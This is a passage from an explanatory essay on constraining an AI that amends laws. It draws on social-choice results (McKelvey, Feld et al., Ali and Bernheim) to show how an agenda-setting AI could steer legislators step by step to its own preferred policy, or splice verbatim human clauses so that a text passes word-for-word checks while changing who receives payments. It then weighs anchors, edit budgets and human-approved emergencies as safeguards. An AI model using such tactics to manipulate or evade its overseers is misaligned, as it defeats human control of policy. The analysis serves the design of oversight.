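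The government could require the AI to pick the proposal that scores highest before any amendment. Over a century, the unamended rebate pays a household $2,400, while the housing Act pays up to $9,600 in four years, so the AI would have to pick the housing Act. But the AI would also have to pass over an excellent proposal if a misprint ruined its score. Letting people choose the proposal avoids this, but it takes away the choice the AI was there to make.

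### Clauses from different proposals

If the AI may combine proposals, it can write a new policy without writing a word. Suppose somebody has proposed a Tenant Survey Act with two sections:

1. The housing office surveys every household once a year.
2. In this Act, each adult living at an address is a household.

The definition makes sense for a survey that should reach every adult. If the AI adds both sections to the end of the housing Act, "this Act" refers to the combined text, and the definition applies to the payments too:

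| | Housing Act alone | Combined Act |
|---|---|---|
| A renter living alone on $30,000 | $200 a month | $200 a month |
| Two renters who earn $15,000 each | $200 | $400 |
| Two renters who earn $25,000 each | Nothing, because they earn $50,000 together | $400 |
| A homeowner on $150,000 whose spouse has no income and owns nothing | Nothing | $200 for the spouse |

If the 10,000 households in the original scheme contain 17,000 adults, payments to those households alone rise from $24 million to $40.8 million a year. The spouse of a rich homeowner also qualifies, though neither proposal's drafters wanted that. Every sentence would still pass a check that it appears word for word in some human proposal.

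A hundred proposals with 20 sections each contain 2,000 sections, from which the AI could assemble about 265 trillion different five-section Acts.

Voting on each clause separately wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose five legislators vote on three clauses from different proposals. Legislators 1, 2 and 3 each like only one clause, and each likes a different one. Legislators 4 and 5 like all three. Every clause passes by three votes to two, but the first three legislators each dislike two of the three clauses, and together they could vote down the whole Act.

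### A majority for every step

Votes on successive amendments can move a policy even further from where it started. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) treats policies as points in a space of two or more dimensions, where each voter prefers whichever of two policies is closer to their ideal point. It shows that if no policy beats every other in a majority vote, a chain of majority votes can lead from almost any policy to any other, with the new policy winning each vote.

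Three legislators are enough for an example. Legislator A wants to pay renters $200 a month and homeowners nothing. B wants the opposite, and C wants $200 for both. The AI starts from a proposal to pay each group $150 and puts three amendments to the vote:

| | Renters | Homeowners | In favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | $150 | $150 | |
| First amendment | $60 | $60 | A and B |
| Second amendment | $330 | $60 | A and C |
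| Third amendment | $330 | $330 | B and C |

Each amendment brings the policy closer to what two of the three legislators want. Yet all three prefer the original proposal to the final result, which exceeds every payment any of them asked for. The explainer *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting* quotes McKelvey's conclusion that a series of votes can end even at such "Pareto dominated" points, and illustrates the method with five voters.

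A policy that beats all others almost never exists in two or more dimensions. McKelvey (1979) found in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that such chains can generally be expected to connect almost any two policies. The assumptions about the voters and the agenda are more restrictive. Whoever sets the agenda must know the voters' preferences and may propose any number of amendments, however different from the last version. Voters must judge each amendment as if it were the last, and must vote for even tiny improvements, such as the third amendment in the example, which brings the policy only about $4 closer to B's ideal.

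Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) argue in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that the theorem exaggerates the danger in practice. They use the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side. If the yolk's radius is *r*, each vote can move the policy at most 2*r* further from the yolk's center. For A, B and C, *r* is about $59, so reaching a policy that pays each group $2,000 would take at least 23 votes. They expect the yolk to be small when there are many voters, which would slow the drift further.

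They also find a strong effect from limiting how far each proposal may differ from the last version. With a yolk of radius 1 and steps of at most 6, the greatest possible outward movement per vote falls as the policy moves away:

| Distance from the center | Greatest outward movement in one vote |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 0.2 |

A limit on each amendment is therefore useful even with a moving anchor, as long as people vote on every step. Feld and colleagues suggest that such a limit would eventually stop the drift in two dimensions but not in more, although they did not try to prove it. Most legislation involves more than two dimensions. Their model also uses distances between policies, which a word count doesn't measure.

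### Legislators who look ahead

One might hope that experienced legislators would see where the series was leading and reject the first amendment. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, show that foresight may not help if the agenda setter can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote. In an example based on theirs, an AI prefers version 3 of a bill to version 2, version 2 to version 1, and version 1 to the original. The legislators rank them like this:

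| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator 1 | Original | Version 3 | Version 2 | Version 1 |
| Legislator 2 | Version 2 | Version 1 | Original | Version 3 |
| Legislator 3 | Version 1 | Original | Version 3 | Version 2 |

All three legislators prefer the original to version 3. But with one vote left, the AI can replace the original with version 1, version 1 with version 2, or version 2 with version 3, because a majority supports each change.

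With two votes left, if the legislators reject version 1, they will face it again in the last vote, where it would pass. If they accept it, they will end up with version 2, which legislators 1 and 2 prefer to version 1, so those two vote to accept version 1. With three votes left, rejecting version 1 would lead to version 2, while accepting it would lead to version 3. Legislators 1 and 3 prefer version 3 to version 2, so they accept version 1, and the AI eventually gets version 3, its favorite. Every legislator would rather have kept the original, but none can promise how they will vote later.

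Ali and colleagues prove that an agenda setter with enough rounds always gets its favorite policy if every other policy has an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. This condition almost always holds in their standard spatial model with three or more dimensions. Adding money transfers to any decision has the same effect, and three rounds are then enough under majority rule. They note that a deadline helps the setter, since setters have much less agenda power in other models with no last round.

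A final vote between the amended version and the original proposal also weakens this power, as it did for the three districts that divided $24 million. In the current example, the AI could then get only version 1 passed, and A, B and C would unanimously reject payments of $330. Requiring every legislator to approve every amendment would also prevent these cycles, because nobody would accept a step that made the final result worse for them, but one legislator could then block the correction of a misprint.

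### Keeping the original as the anchor

Measuring every amendment from the original proposal is the simplest way to stop drift. With a ten-word limit, the AI could never move the text more than ten words from the original, however many rounds it had. But changes that people make to the law themselves would also count toward the limit. Suppose rents rise sharply in 2028, and the legislature increases the housing payments to $300 and repeals the hotel levy. Those changes take ten word edits, which would use up the AI's allowance even though it had changed nothing.

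A better rule lets human changes move the anchor but not the AI's changes. Officials would keep a second copy of the Act that contains only the changes people made. If the AI had changed "form" to "terms", the copy would say "$300" and "form". This rule is hard to apply when people edit the AI's wording. If the legislature later changes "terms of application" to "reasonable terms of application", it may have accepted "terms" or only tried to limit the damage. The anchor should move to the AI's wording only after a vote in which legislators see the whole difference from their own last text.

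A fixed anchor also becomes less useful as the world changes. Changing ten words may be plenty to keep an Act working for two years but far too little to keep it working for twenty. The AI would then have to send the Act back to people, who might take years to write a replacement.

### A budget for all changes

A cumulative budget counts every change the AI has made, including those it later reversed. If the AI raises the payment to $210 and then returns it to $200, the text is the same as before, but the AI has used two words of its budget. This prevents an AI from trying one version after another until one passes, but it also discourages useful experiments.

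If the edits from all rounds total at most 50 words, the final text is within 50 words of the original. A limit on total KL divergence doesn't keep the final distribution close to the original in this way if the base distribution changes between rounds. Eight rounds with KL divergences adding up to at most 0.8 nats were enough to make the one-in-a-million disaster certain. To prevent this, officials would have to measure every round from the same human distribution, which gets older every year.

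Any budget can also run out at a bad time. If the AI has used its 50 words on small improvements before an epidemic closes the hotels, it can't repair the levy. Renewing the budget every year would help, but ten new words a year would still allow 500 words of drift in 50 years. Humans would need to approve emergency allowances, since an AI that could declare its own emergencies could exceed the budget whenever it chose.

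### Limiting combinations

The government could count every word the AI adds to the chosen proposal as an insertion, even if the word comes from another human text. The survey's 12-word definition would then exceed a ten-word limit, but a shorter one, such as "Each adult is a household", would still pass.

Another rule could preserve the scope of imported text. When the AI adds the survey to the housing Act, it would change "In this Act" to "In the survey sections". Copying the definition verbatim would avoid these few word edits but change who receives payments, so a limit that rewards exact copying favors the more dangerous version. The drawback of the rule is that "household" would have two meanings in the Act.

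Forbidding combinations entirely would be safer, and Ali and colleagues give a further reason to do so. If each series of votes concerns only one or two dimensions of policy and allows no side payments, an agenda setter is generally no longer guaranteed its favorite result. But some problems require a package. After a flood, a government might need payments for tenants, faster building permits and a new tax, and separate votes could approve the payments but not the tax to fund them.
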